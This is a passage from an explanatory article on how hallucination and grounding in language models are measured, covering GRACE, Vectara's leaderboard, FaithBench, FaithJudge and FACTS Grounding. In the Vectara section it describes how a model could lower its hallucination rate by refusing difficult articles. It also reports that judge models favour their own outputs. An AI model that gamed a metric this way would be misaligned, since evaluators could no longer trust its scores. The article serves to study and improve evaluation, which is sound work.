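The source supports the first and third claims. It does not support the second, because the closure depends on whether the council finds the money. The judge is right to reject that claim, but the splitter introduced the error that lowers the score from 100% to 67%.

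Losing a qualifier can also hide an error. In an example from *GRACE*, a model changes the source's claim that "almost all" advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas to say that "every" advance does. If a splitter shortened the model's claim to "Advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas", a judge would probably accept it, and the score would not count the overstatement.

The obvious remedy is to keep conditions and qualifiers attached, so that "Mill Road library will close in June if the council does not raise £40,000" is one claim. But a longer claim with several parts can again be partly right, which is the problem that splitting was meant to solve.

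Even a splitter that preserves meaning affects the score, because every claim has equal weight. Suppose an answer is true except for one false claim. If the splitter divides the true part into two claims, the score is 2/3, or 67%. If it divides that part into five, the score is 5/6, or 83%. Scores from different splitters are therefore not comparable, and the effect of upgrading the splitter can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the equal weighting.

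### Citation precision and recall

Many systems that answer from retrieved documents attach citations, and a reader who wants to check a statement will usually open only the page it cites. The claim-level scores above don't test whether the right page is attached. Citation recall and citation precision do, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, lists both among the measures of faithfulness. ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, uses them as follows:

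- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A statement without a citation counts as a failure.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to supporting their statement. A citation fails if the statement lacks full support, or if the cited passage gives no support by itself and the others are enough without it.

Take an answer with four statements and five citations:

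| Statement | Cited passages | Statement supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, which supports it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | A and B, which support it only together | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | C, which supports it, and D, which is irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%, and citation precision is 4/5, or 80%. If the fourth statement comes from a retrieved passage that the model did not cite, a RAGAS score could still be 100%. Citing every passage after every statement could raise recall but would lower precision.

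In early search products, a citation was little evidence that a sentence was accurate. When Min and colleagues tested Perplexity on writing biographies, it attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. Later audits of live search products also found citation errors.

### MÖVE: choosing models for German public administration

Public authorities choosing a language model have an obvious reason to ask for a score of how well its answers are grounded in documents. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 models for the German public sector, using ten German-language datasets. The tasks include summarising documents and answering questions about a supplied text. It treats hallucination as a separate criterion, alongside others such as energy consumption and transparency.

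Dalerci and colleagues consider faithfulness often more pressing than factuality for public-sector staff, who typically work with particular documents. For question answering, they draw on the RAGAS metric, which suits that priority because it compares an answer only with the text supplied.

A benefits office therefore can't tell from a good score whether the supplied regulation is still in force, or whether the answer leaves out an exception that decides an applicant's case. MÖVE evaluates models rather than complete systems, so it doesn't measure how often a search component would fetch the wrong regulation. An office that deploys a model with its own search tool would have to test the two together.

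A model's score on question answering is not a reliable guide to its performance on other tasks, because the best models differed from task to task. Model size alone was a poor predictor of quality.

### GRACE: an unfaithful step behind a correct answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A metric that checks only the final answer misses errors in that reasoning, so *GRACE* labels every step. A step is faithful if each claim it introduces is supported by the supplied text or follows logically from it. *GRACE* doesn't test whether the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

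The researchers took questions from four existing datasets. Two require a model to connect facts from several Wikipedia passages, and two contain logic problems from exams. Ten models answered the questions step by step, with instructions to use only the supplied text, and produced about 160,000 chains of reasoning. Three judge models then labelled every step, and in 79.2% of cases all three agreed on whether the step was faithful.

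For the test set, the researchers picked chains on which the judges disagreed. The set has 437 chains with 2,044 steps. Four annotators worked in two pairs, each pair labelling its own share of the chains, and a fifth settled disagreements within a pair. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

*GRACE* also sorts the errors into eight types. In the Wikipedia questions, these include contradictions, unsupported additions, mixing up two people or places, and neglecting evidence. In one case of neglected evidence, a model wrote that the date the Circus Maximus was built wasn't in the references, although it was. In the logic problems, models reversed an argument, misread its claim, broke a stated rule or drew too strong a conclusion.

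Annotators marked 44% and 49% of steps as unfaithful in the two Wikipedia datasets, and about 30% in each of the logic datasets. These rates are probably well above the same models' rates on ordinary questions, because selecting for disagreement among judges tends to favor difficult cases. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer.

One question asked for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The supplied passages mentioned his first club, IF Brommapojkarna, and described Stockholm Arlanda Airport, but they didn't state where the club was based. The model added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. The annotators marked this step as unfaithful, although it is true and "Stockholm Arlanda Airport" was the expected answer.

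The added knowledge did no harm in this case, but adding knowledge would be dangerous with a confidential contract or a recent change in the law, where what the model learned in training may be wrong. Other chains reached the right answer because the model corrected itself. In one, it treated a man who sold a faulty bicycle as having committed fraud, then corrected this in the next step because the rule required him to know about the fault. The 49.5% therefore includes both shortcuts that happened to work and errors that the model corrected, and a developer would want to treat these differently.

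Finding such steps automatically is still difficult. *GRACE* scores detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the unfaithful steps and raises few false alarms. The best model tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 81.5, followed by GPT-5.4 at 78.5 and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B at 77.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8. When the models also had to name the type of error, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 72.1 and GPT-5.4 only 58.4.

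Two inexpensive changes made the models considerably better at finding unfaithful steps. Giving Gemma-4-31B the list of error types and asking it to name the type of each error raised its score from 68.8 to 77.5. Training the small Qwen3-8B on chains that the three judges had labelled raised its score from 49.6 to 71.2.

The comparison isn't quite fair to two of the Qwen models in the ranking, however, because they were also among the three judges whose disagreements determined the test set. The set therefore concentrates on cases those models found hard, and their scores of about 75 may understate how well they would do on a neutral sample.

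## Vectara's leaderboard: scoring summaries with a trained detector

Someone choosing a model for a document tool can look up its hallucination rate in a public table instead of testing it. The Californian company Vectara launched a widely used one, the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, in November 2023, and it covered more than 130 models by 2025. Vectara asks every model to summarise the same articles, and a detector marks each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. "Hallucination" here means content that the article doesn't support, even if it is true.

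Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, access to the detector, and a tool that corrects hallucinations. The leaderboard also includes Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which ranked fifth in August 2025. Still, most of the criticism below comes from Vectara's own researchers and their academic colleagues, including some criticism of the detector.

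### How a summary becomes a number

For its first two years, the leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives their median length as about 217 words, with a quarter having 42 words or fewer. Vectara prompted each model to use only the passage and to write a concise summary of its core information. It set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next word and gave nearly the same summary each time.

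The detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), named after Simon Mark Hughes, who led its development. It takes an article and a summary and returns a consistency score between 0 (no support) and 1 (full support), much like the entailment models of 2020. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the 2024 announcement of a new version, compares two versions of the detector on a summary of a short description of the film *Boyhood*. The description doesn't name the film's director or writers, but the summary says that Richard Linklater directed it and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The open version of HHEM-1.0 gave this summary 0.98, a clear pass, while HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26, a clear fail.

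A new detector can therefore change a model's rate even when the model hasn't changed. In the first table, Vectara put Llama 2 70B at 5.1%. By August 2025, with HHEM-2.1 as the detector, the figure was 5.9%. Llama 2's weights are fixed, so the difference presumably comes from the test. GPT-4's rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8%, though OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime.

Vectara uses a detector rather than a judge model partly because the detector is faster, which matters when a hundred models each summarise thousands of articles. On a 4,096-token text, HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card, whereas the RAGAS metric with GPT-4 as judge could take 35 seconds.

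### Hallucination rate, answer rate and summary length

The leaderboard reports three main figures for each model:

- The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that score below 0.5.
- The answer rate is the share of articles that the model summarised at all.
- The average summary length is the number of words per summary.

Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are difficult, and a model makes an error in 40 of those and in 18 of the other 900. Its hallucination rate is 5.8%. If it refuses all the difficult ones, the rate falls to 2.0% and the answer rate to 90%, although its summaries are no better.

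On the old set, Vectara dealt with refusals by calculating rates only on the 831 documents that every model had summarised. Most of those refusals seem to have come from content filters that reacted to particular words. On the current set, Vectara calculates each model's rate on the documents that model summarised, which makes the answer rate more important. Its chart of the best 25 models left out any that answered fewer than 95% of the requests.

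The hallucination rate is scored per summary, so a longer summary has more chances to fail. In August 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% with summaries of 65 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 4.5% with summaries of 116 words. If Claude's errors were spread evenly over its words, cutting its summaries to 65 words would reduce its rate to about 2.5%, closing about half of the gap between the two models.

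None of the three figures measures omissions or penalises copying. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well by copying, but they consider the test useful because models still make errors when they summarise normally.

Small differences near the top of the old table also mean very little. On their high reasoning settings, OpenAI's o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% and GPT-5 had 1.4%, a difference of about five summaries across 831 documents. The tiny Qwen3-0.6B, at 3.7%, ranked above Claude Opus 4.1, at 4.2%. This doesn't show that Qwen3-0.6B is safer for summarising a contract, because the test documents were so short and simple that there was little to get wrong.

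### FaithBench: where detectors and people disagree

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how far the detectors can be trusted by having people label summaries from the leaderboard. The researchers chose ten models from eight families, mostly small and cheap versions. They ran five detectors and judge models, including the open version of HHEM-2.1, on the summaries and kept the articles whose summaries produced the most disagreement. Removing garbled passages left 66 articles and 660 summaries. Some of the articles were trick passages from earlier datasets, such as one that combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

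Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published on hallucination at major conferences, marked every suspect span and gave it one of three labels:

- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- Benign: the article doesn't support it, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Unwanted: it contradicts the article, or it is an addition that is neither inferable from the article nor true.

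The *Boyhood* summary shows why the distinction is useful. Linklater did direct the film, so that detail would count as benign, but he wrote it alone, so the added co-writer would count as unwanted.

Even experts sometimes agreed no better than chance when they labelled summaries independently. After they discussed their differences, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) reached 0.75 for distinguishing unwanted summaries from consistent ones, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

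The table gives the share of summaries with at least one error for six of the ten models, first counting only unwanted errors and then adding the other two kinds.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 59% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 79% | 85% |
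| Command-R | 74% | 84% | 93% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made fewer unwanted errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it ranked well below Gemini when all errors were counted, because it often added true background information. An insurer summarizing claims files might object to such additions, while a student reading about a film might like them. Readers can't tell from a single hallucination rate whether it counts these additions as errors.

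The researchers picked difficult articles, so these high rates don't describe ordinary use. But the articles come from the leaderboard's own set, so the rates can be used to check it. People found unwanted errors in about 70% of Qwen2.5-7B's summaries, or more than 40. The leaderboard's rate for that model in August 2025 was 2.8%, or at most 28 summaries out of 1,000. So HHEM must have missed a good number of errors, even if all the other articles were summarised perfectly. For GPT-4o, people found unwanted errors in about 25 summaries, while the leaderboard's rate amounts to at most 15.

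Bao and colleagues measured the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. The open version of HHEM-2.1 scored 51%, Vectara's commercial version scored 56%, and GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scored highest at 58%.

That sounds worse than it is, because the researchers chose cases on which several of the tested detectors disagreed, as *GRACE* also did. On RAGTruth summaries, which were not selected this way, Tamber and colleagues found balanced accuracy of 64% for the open HHEM and 85% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. But the difficult cases matter more as models improve and make fewer obvious errors.

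### FaithJudge: grading with annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, an alternative to HHEM that uses the human labels. A judge model receives an article and other models' summaries of it, in which annotators have marked and labelled the errors and linked them to the relevant passages. It then grades a new summary of the same article. The examples help because different models tend to make mistakes on the same passages. If three models have confused the two people in a trap article, the judge can check a fourth model's summary for the same mistake.

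To test the method, the researchers used an enlarged FaithBench with 75 articles. For each summary, they gave the judge the other nine summaries of the article with their labels, then compared the judge's verdict with the human verdict. They left out summaries whose worst error was benign or questionable.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Open HHEM-2.1, whole summary at once | 52.6% |
| Open HHEM-2.1, claim by claim | 66.7% |
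| GPT-4o without examples, best prompt | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high without examples, best prompt | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o with FaithJudge | 79.5% |
| o3-mini-high with FaithJudge | 84.0% |

Better models helped only a little, while the examples added about 15 points. HHEM also improved a lot when it checked one claim at a time, perhaps because a small error hardly affects the score of an otherwise accurate summary. But on a set of meeting summaries, checking claims separately made it less accurate.

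The best version of FaithJudge passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors (19%) and flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It was unreliable on benign additions, passing 50 of 84. When the researchers counted benign and questionable summaries as errors, its balanced accuracy fell to 77.6% on the subset they use for their leaderboard. The same judge without examples scored 65.2%.

FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the opposite order to the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's existing leaderboard.

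The researchers built a second leaderboard on FaithJudge, using 72 FaithBench articles and 439 RAGTruth sources, which add question answering and data-to-text tasks. Hallucination rates are much higher there: 15.9% for GPT-4o, compared with 1.5% on the old leaderboard, and 12.5% for o3-mini-high, compared with 0.8%. The material is harder because the researchers dropped every RAGTruth source on which none of the original six models had made an error.

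The choice of judge also has a large effect on the rate. Three judges graded the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini itself flagged 31, o3-mini-high flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, so the rate ranged from 6% to 14%. But all three judges ranked the three tested models in almost the same order. Such a table is therefore safer for comparing models than for predicting how often a user will meet an error.

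FaithJudge works only on sources for which people have already annotated several summaries, so it can't replace HHEM everywhere. A developer can use it to compare new models on a fixed set of articles, but not to check a summary of a document that a customer has just uploaded.

### The larger set of late 2025

By 2025, so many models had rates of 1% or 2% that the leaderboard could barely separate them. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the 1,000 documents with 7,731 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are what Vectara calls high-complexity texts. One example, from a processor's technical manual, explains how the voltages on 16 pins determine the order in which the device tries to start up.

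The articles are also much longer, ranging from 50 to 24,000 words according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co. Vectara keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the detector's results.

The prompt is also stricter. It tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and to keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length. It also includes a sentence the model can use to decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

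Most rates rose sharply, but not all of them:

| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning setting) | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5 fell from far ahead of Flash-Lite on the old set to far behind it on the new one, so even how two models rank on short news articles is a poor guide to how they rank on long and technical documents.

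Longer summaries may explain part of the rise. At GPT-5's old error rate per word, a 500-word summary would fail about 7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the 96-word summaries it wrote on the old set. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for complex ones.

The detector changed as well. The new leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3, which Vectara sells through its platform. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of its products, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of the faulty summaries in RAGTruth, and the open HHEM-2.1 caught at most 38%. If the old leaderboard's detector was closer to the open version, some of the rise comes from errors the old detector would have missed. It isn't clear which version the old leaderboard used. Tamber and colleagues write that it used the open one, but Vectara's repository names the commercial HHEM-2.1.

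On summaries of shorter meeting transcripts, HHEM-2.3 caught only 59% of the faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy of 78% implies that it also flagged about 3% of the sound ones. At that false alarm rate, a model that made no errors would score about 3%, close to the leader's 3.3%. The rate may well be lower on the leaderboard's own articles, but Vectara's announcement includes no human labels for them. In the product comparison, the group with the longest sources starts at 4,608 characters, or roughly 800 words, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector handles a 24,000-word article.

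### Do reasoning models make more errors?

Vectara points out that many of the models with rates above 10% are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The suspicion that reasoning models summarize less faithfully dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3% on the old set and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, had 3.9%.

Xu and Mendelevitch concluded in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* that reasoning was probably not the main cause of R1's hallucinations. R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding correct information that wasn't in the article, which made many of its errors benign. Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, told Semafor that the fine-tuning was at fault, because a developer who trains a model to reason has to make sure it keeps its other abilities.

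R1's additions also led judge models to make mistakes. When Vectara simply asked a judge whether a summary contained hallucinations, the judge agreed with human annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, compared with 88% for HHEM. Agreement rose to 78% when Vectara told the judge to go through the summary sentence by sentence. With the simpler prompt, the judge had presumably accepted true statements without checking whether each one was in the article.

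The old table contains better evidence on reasoning, because it lists some models more than once with different settings. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 4.9% with minimal reasoning and 1.4% with high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.4% without extended thinking and 4.5% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini had 6.8% on low, 4.6% on the default setting and 5.1% on high. So on short articles, more reasoning either reduced errors or made little difference.

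That may not hold for long documents, where a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to draw conclusions that the article doesn't state. The new prompt forbids such inferences. Testing one model at several settings on the new set would be a direct way to check, but Vectara's announcement compares only different models, which also differ in their training and in how much they write.

These results are from late 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Vectara was still updating the repository in May 2026.

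## FACTS Grounding: scoring long answers with judge models

Vectara's leaderboard tests summaries, and every model gets the same prompt. People also ask models for many other things from a document, such as one fact from a contract or a comparison of two treatments described in a study. In December 2024, Google released FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that covers such requests and scores the answers with prompted judge models instead of a trained detector. Google makes several of the models that rank near the top, and it owns Kaggle, the data-science platform that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard.

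### The requests

Outside contractors wrote 1,719 requests for the benchmark. Each comes with a document or a set of reviews from the web, and with a system instruction to answer only from that text.

In one example, a user with a sister in New York asks how skyscraper window-washing robots work and what they mean for people who do that job now. In another, the whole request is "What did the first circuit conclude?", about a document on federal marijuana prosecutions. Some instructions also constrain the format. One is to list the economists named in a text, with exactly three bullet points in each section, so a model might invent a third point when the text contains only two.

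Jacovi and colleagues published 860 of the examples and kept 859 private so that developers can't train on them. A model's score is its average over both halves. The documents were already on the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the requests are new and the benchmark scores only whether the answer keeps to the document. But familiarity could still help a model read a document correctly, so models might make more errors on a company's confidential files.

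Medical and legal texts make up about half of the documents. Most tasks involve finding facts or finding and summarising them, and fewer than 4% are plain summaries. The longest document has 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). The average is 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words at the same ratio, so the score mostly reflects performance on documents of a few pages.

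The contractors avoided requests that call for creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, and Jacovi and colleagues removed any that remained. Google DeepMind explains that such requests might test advanced reasoning as well as grounding. Leaving them out makes a failure easier to interpret, but also makes the benchmark easier than much real work. If a pharmacist asks whether the dose in a guideline suits a particular patient, the answer requires both expertise and arithmetic, and a FACTS score is little help in predicting how often a model will get such questions wrong.

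### What a response needs to pass

A response must be grounded and must answer the request. In the first version of the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether responses met both requirements.

To assess grounding, Gemini and GPT-4o are prompted to check the response sentence by sentence. They label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and must quote the passage that supports or contradicts it. In the prompt's example, the document states only that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Bananas are green" is therefore contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

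A response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim, which puts models that write longer answers at a disadvantage. Each judge's score for a model is the share of the model's responses that the judge passes, and the leaderboard averages the three judges' scores.

If the judges checked only grounding, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. Asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, it could reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The report fully supports that reply, so the judges also rate whether each response has no issues, minor issues or major issues in following the user's instructions. If all three judges find major issues, the response is ineligible and counts as a failure, even if it is well grounded.

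Jacovi and colleagues report that this filter lowers a model's score by 1% to 5%. In their published averages, the drop ranges from 0.4 points for OpenAI's o1-preview to 2.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Flash led before filtering, but its score fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, and the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash took the lead with 83.6%.

The filter catches only the worst evasions. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 responses that people had labelled, about a third of which seem to have been ineligible. Claude caught 37% of those, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Because all three judges must agree, the filter can't have caught more than 19%. Jacovi and colleagues required unanimity to keep the benchmark focused on grounding. But a response that gives two of the five reasons in a report would probably pass, so the benchmark barely measures omissions.

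### How often the judges were wrong

To choose the grounding prompts, Jacovi and colleagues had people label about 400 responses and then tried seven prompts with each judge. The table compares the prompt they chose with the simplest one, which has the judge give a single verdict on the whole response. The false rejection rate is the share of grounded responses that the judge marks as ungrounded.

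| Judge | False acceptance, simplest prompt | False acceptance, chosen prompt | False rejection, chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 45% | 11% |

Gemini and GPT-4o judged almost every response to be grounded when given the simplest prompt. Having them check each response sentence by sentence helped a great deal, as it did when Vectara used a judge on DeepSeek-R1's summaries, but Gemini still passed more than half of the ungrounded responses.

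One stricter prompt made GPT-4o check each sentence a second time against the passage it had quoted. With this prompt, it passed only 18% of the ungrounded responses, but it also failed 39% of the grounded ones. A developer who wants to catch errors before customers read them might accept many false alarms. For a leaderboard, separating good models from bad ones matters more, and both types of mistake make the judge worse at that.

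### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate what share of a model's responses is really grounded. The judge passes most of the grounded responses and also some of the ungrounded ones:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

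Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a false acceptance rate of 0.5645 and a false rejection rate of 0.0523, so the denominator is 1 − 0.5645 − 0.0523 = 0.3832. If it passes 90% of one model's responses and 87% of another's, the first model's true rate is (0.90 − 0.5645) ÷ 0.3832, or about 88%, and the second's is (0.87 − 0.5645) ÷ 0.3832, or about 80%. A three-point gap on the leaderboard would then correspond to a real gap of about eight points.

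The reason is that this judge's scores fall within a narrow range. A model with no grounded responses would still score 56%, and a perfect model would score 95%. For the average of the three judges, the range is about 45% to 89%. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 85.8% before the eligibility filter, so it was already close to the score a perfect model would have received from these judges.

The next table applies the correction to six of the models that Jacovi and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the judge's score followed by the corrected estimate. The judge's scores are averaged over the public and private halves, before the eligibility filter is applied.

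| Model | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.1% → 90% | 81.4% → 97% | 85.0% → 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% → 88% | 74.6% → 84% | 83.6% → 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% → 83% | 73.3% → 81% | 85.0% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 81% | 73.8% → 82% | 78.3% → 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.9% → 66% | 63.6% → 62% | 71.1% → 60% |
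| o1-preview | 69.6% → 34% | 51.7% → 38% | 65.2% → 46% |

The corrected estimates are closer to each other than the raw scores in every row. For GPT-4o mini, the three judges' raw scores span 18 points, while the corrected estimates span only about 7. This is some evidence that the correction works, since the judges scored the same responses. The correction also lowers the estimated share of o1-preview's responses that were grounded, from a raw average of more than 60% to less than half.

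These estimates are still rough because the published error rates correspond to only 62 ungrounded responses, of which Gemini passed 35. With a sample this small, its real false acceptance rate could be between about 44% and 68%. Across that range, an observed score of 90% would correspond to a true rate between 82% and 91%, and an observed 87% to one between 71% and 85%.

The formula also assumes that a judge makes mistakes equally often on every model's responses, which is unlikely. A judge has more chances to catch a response with five ungrounded sentences than a long one with a single slip. The best models' faulty responses are probably of the second kind. If so, judges pass more of them than the test indicates, and those models' scores are too high even after correction.

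### Judges that grade their own models

A judge's error rate can also depend on which model wrote the response. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own outputs 3.23 points higher on average than those of other models. Google DeepMind says it uses judges from three companies for this reason.

A judge model may give higher scores to answers written in its own style. It may also miss its own errors. If Claude misreads a clause in a contract when writing an answer, it will probably misread the same clause when checking that answer.

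The final score averages three judges, so a 3.23-point bonus from one judge to its own model adds about 1.1 points. That is more than the final gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro (80.0%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.4%). Both models were also judges, so their bonuses should roughly cancel, but a model from a company with no judge on the panel would get no bonus.

The table above contains a possible instance. Claude's corrected estimate for its own responses is 91%, against 83% and 81% from the other judges. But nearly all of the difference comes from the public half of the examples, where Claude's estimate is 98%. On the private half it is 85%, much closer to the others. The numbers are so noisy that the result for a single model is weak evidence.

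### Version 2: the same requests with new judges

A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version. It kept the requests and documents but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed the grounding prompt.

They tested old and new judges on another 320 responses with human labels. The published precision and recall figures work out to 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses, which gives these error rates:

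| Judge | Prompt | False acceptance | False rejection | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 85% | 1% | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | old | 71% | 12% | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 72% | 21% | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 51% | 17% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | new | 32% | 27% | 65.2 |

Cheng and colleagues selected the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying ungrounded and grounded responses.

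Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 of the 320 responses as ungrounded, but 42 of those were grounded. It caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and missed the other 35. Its F1 is therefore 46 on ungrounded responses and 85 on grounded ones, for an average of 65. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses, but it also flagged 69 grounded ones. When either judge flags a response, the response is more likely to be grounded than ungrounded.

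A judge that passed every response would have a macro-F1 of 44 on this set, so 65 is a clear improvement. But that judge would be right 79% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), so accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when most responses are good.

The new prompt mattered at least as much as the new models. With the old prompt, GPT-5 passed 72% of the ungrounded responses, about as many as GPT-4o did. The new prompt cut that to 32% but raised false rejections from 7% to 27%. Cheng and colleagues picked these two judges from more than a dozen combinations of model and prompt using the same 320 responses, so the judges may do a little worse on new responses.

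The results for the old judges show that the correction formula can give very different scores depending on which responses are used to test the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the ungrounded responses in the first test set and 85% in the second, and the rates for GPT-4o and Claude also rose steeply. Some of the increase might come from differences in the prompts, since the first version used one prompt for Claude and another for the other two, while the later paper refers to a single old prompt. But the second set probably contained errors that were harder to find. With the error rates from the second set, Gemini's observed scores of 90% and 87% would be corrected to about 35% and 13%, rather than 88% and 80%.

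An evaluator who wants to use the correction should therefore have people label some responses from each model being compared. Labelling a few hundred responses per model would take far less work than labelling them all, and would also let the evaluator check whether the judge is equally reliable for each model.

### What happened to the scores

Scores fell under version 2's new judges, although the requests were the same. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published results, lists 87.8% for the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both figures appear to come from version 1. Under version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%.

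| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8% (preview) | 74.2% | −13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 69.9% | −15.4 |

Stricter judging can explain the drop of nearly 14 points. The preview may also have differed somewhat from the final model, but that can hardly account for so large a drop. At the error rates measured on the 320 responses, the new pair of judges would give a perfect model 78%, so some of the responses counted as failures are good ones that the judges wrongly rejected. The best model's failure rate of a quarter therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers contain an invention.

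A buyer also cannot compare scores from different sources without checking which judge models were used, because anyone can run the public half of the benchmark with any judges. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for "sovereign AI", used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its FACTS Grounding results are therefore not comparable with scores on either of Google's scales.

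The second version is also only one part of a larger suite. The other three parts test whether a model can answer trivia questions from memory, answer harder questions with a search tool, and answer questions about images. All three mainly measure factuality. The overall FACTS score is a plain average of the four parts, and it can hide a weakness in grounding:

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search | Images | FACTS score |
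|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
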